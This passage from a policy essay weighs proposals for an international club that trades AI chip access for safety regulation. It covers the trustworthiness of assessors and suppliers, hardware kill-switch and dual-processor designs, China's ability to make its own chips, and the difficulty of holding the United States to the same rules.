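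Governments could test the models directly, but small changes in a question's wording can alter the results. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a model could cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Proponents reply that a club can certify rules and procedures. An inspector can check whether a country licenses large training runs, makes developers test their models and punishes companies that don't comply. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses governments' efforts against money laundering on 11 outcomes and lists the countries that do badly. Nobody knows exactly how much money criminals launder, but the task force can still judge whether a government is trying to stop them.

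This is a good reply, but it makes the entry terms less predictable. A finance minister can calculate how much a carbon tax would save the country's steel exporters, but has no such way to predict whether foreign assessors will approve of its AI regulator. Assessors could also favour their allies. The AI Diffusion Rule drew similar complaints when it put Poland in a lower group than Italy with no published reasons.

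### Whether recipients could trust the supplier

A state that writes an AI law to get chips needs to be confident that the supply will continue. The United States gave little reason for that confidence when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, and when it cut allied countries off from two Anthropic models in June 2026. A state's carbon tax still brings in revenue if the EU changes its levy, whereas a data centre gradually becomes obsolete without new chips.

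O'Keefe suggests that members could eventually formalize their export controls and adopt procedures to restrain the strongest members from acting alone. This would give recipients more protection than they have now, because the American, Dutch and Japanese controls rest on separate national laws. But a powerful member could still leave the agreement, and O'Keefe does not explain how the others could make it keep supplying chips.

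The supplier also has reason to worry that the recipient will break its promises after the chips arrive. Belfield suggests, among other measures, a component that slows or stops a chip unless someone outside keeps renewing its permission to run. This would let suppliers respond to a breach immediately, without waiting for the chips to become outdated. It would also let them shut down a hospital's computers during an unrelated trade dispute, so a cautious government might prefer a less powerful chip that nobody abroad could turn off.

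In Part III of their study of hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a way for rivals to share control. Each chip would contain two security processors, made by rival blocs to the same specification, and would lock if their outputs did not match. A hidden flaw in one bloc's processor would not be enough to bypass the rules, although either bloc could still lock a chip by making its own processor give a different output. They also warn that a bloc that designed a licensing component alone could use it to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

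The design would cost more, though the proposal suggests that doubling the security overhead from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost might be acceptable. It would also need inspectors at the factories and neutral enclosures that neither side could open. Existing tamper protection may not be good enough. A club could not offer this assurance soon, and chips already in use would not have it.

### States that can make their own chips

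The offer of chips is worth most to a country that has no other supplier. China is the hardest case, since it already makes AI chips and is trying to replace foreign ones. It would be unlikely to accept foreign inspection of its AI developers in return for chips it expected to make itself within a few years.

Belfield argued in 2024 that Chinese independence in advanced chips was years if not decades away, and that American controls would continue whether or not anyone adopted his plan. On that view, his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to the chips. But he expected the international agency to consist of American allies, without China, at least at first.

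His argument is weaker now that Washington considers licences for H200-class chips case by case. If China can get chips by paying a 25% fee, it has little reason to accept safety rules in exchange for them. A chip club needs its suppliers to insist on safety commitments even when a buyer offers money or rare earths.

Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by making China a leader of the coalition. China would join because it feared superintelligence and wanted to verify that the United States had stopped developing it, so the coalition would not need to offer China chips in exchange for joining. They think the two countries could persuade or pressure nearly every other state to join. This makes sense if both governments are convinced of the danger, but Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that neither was concerned enough to agree.

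Market access gives more leverage than compute over a state that makes its own chips, because its AI companies still want foreign customers. It has little effect on AI that a government builds for its own army or police.

### Rules for the supplier

The chip controls on China do not limit what American companies build. This is a serious omission if the aim is to prevent an AI catastrophe, because many of the most advanced developers are in the United States. A recipient of compute could reasonably ask why it should accept inspections when its supplier does not.

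On paper, all four proposals would bind suppliers as well. O'Keefe's safety rules apply to every member. Belfield's proposal would require supplier states to follow the same safeguards as buyers, and Trager and colleagues' proposal would certify every participating government. Scher and colleagues' proposal would ban large training runs in the United States and China, giving up the American lead in AI.

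Enforcing the rules against the strongest supplier, the United States, would be much harder. If the United States failed an inspection, the Netherlands could refuse to sell it lithography machines and Taiwan could refuse to make its chips. Belfield considers a similar threat, in which allies withhold resources from an American AI project that excludes them, but doubts it would be credible because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence. The threat of expulsion is therefore most effective against the states least important to AI development.

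Another gap is that the certification scheme covers only civilian systems, so a government could move its riskiest work into its defence ministry. O'Keefe acknowledges that governments may find it harder to regulate their own projects than private companies, and that they may be lenient with their national champions. Trager and colleagues reply that the private sector does most frontier development and that rules for civilian AI could serve as a testing ground for military agreements, which would take longer to negotiate.
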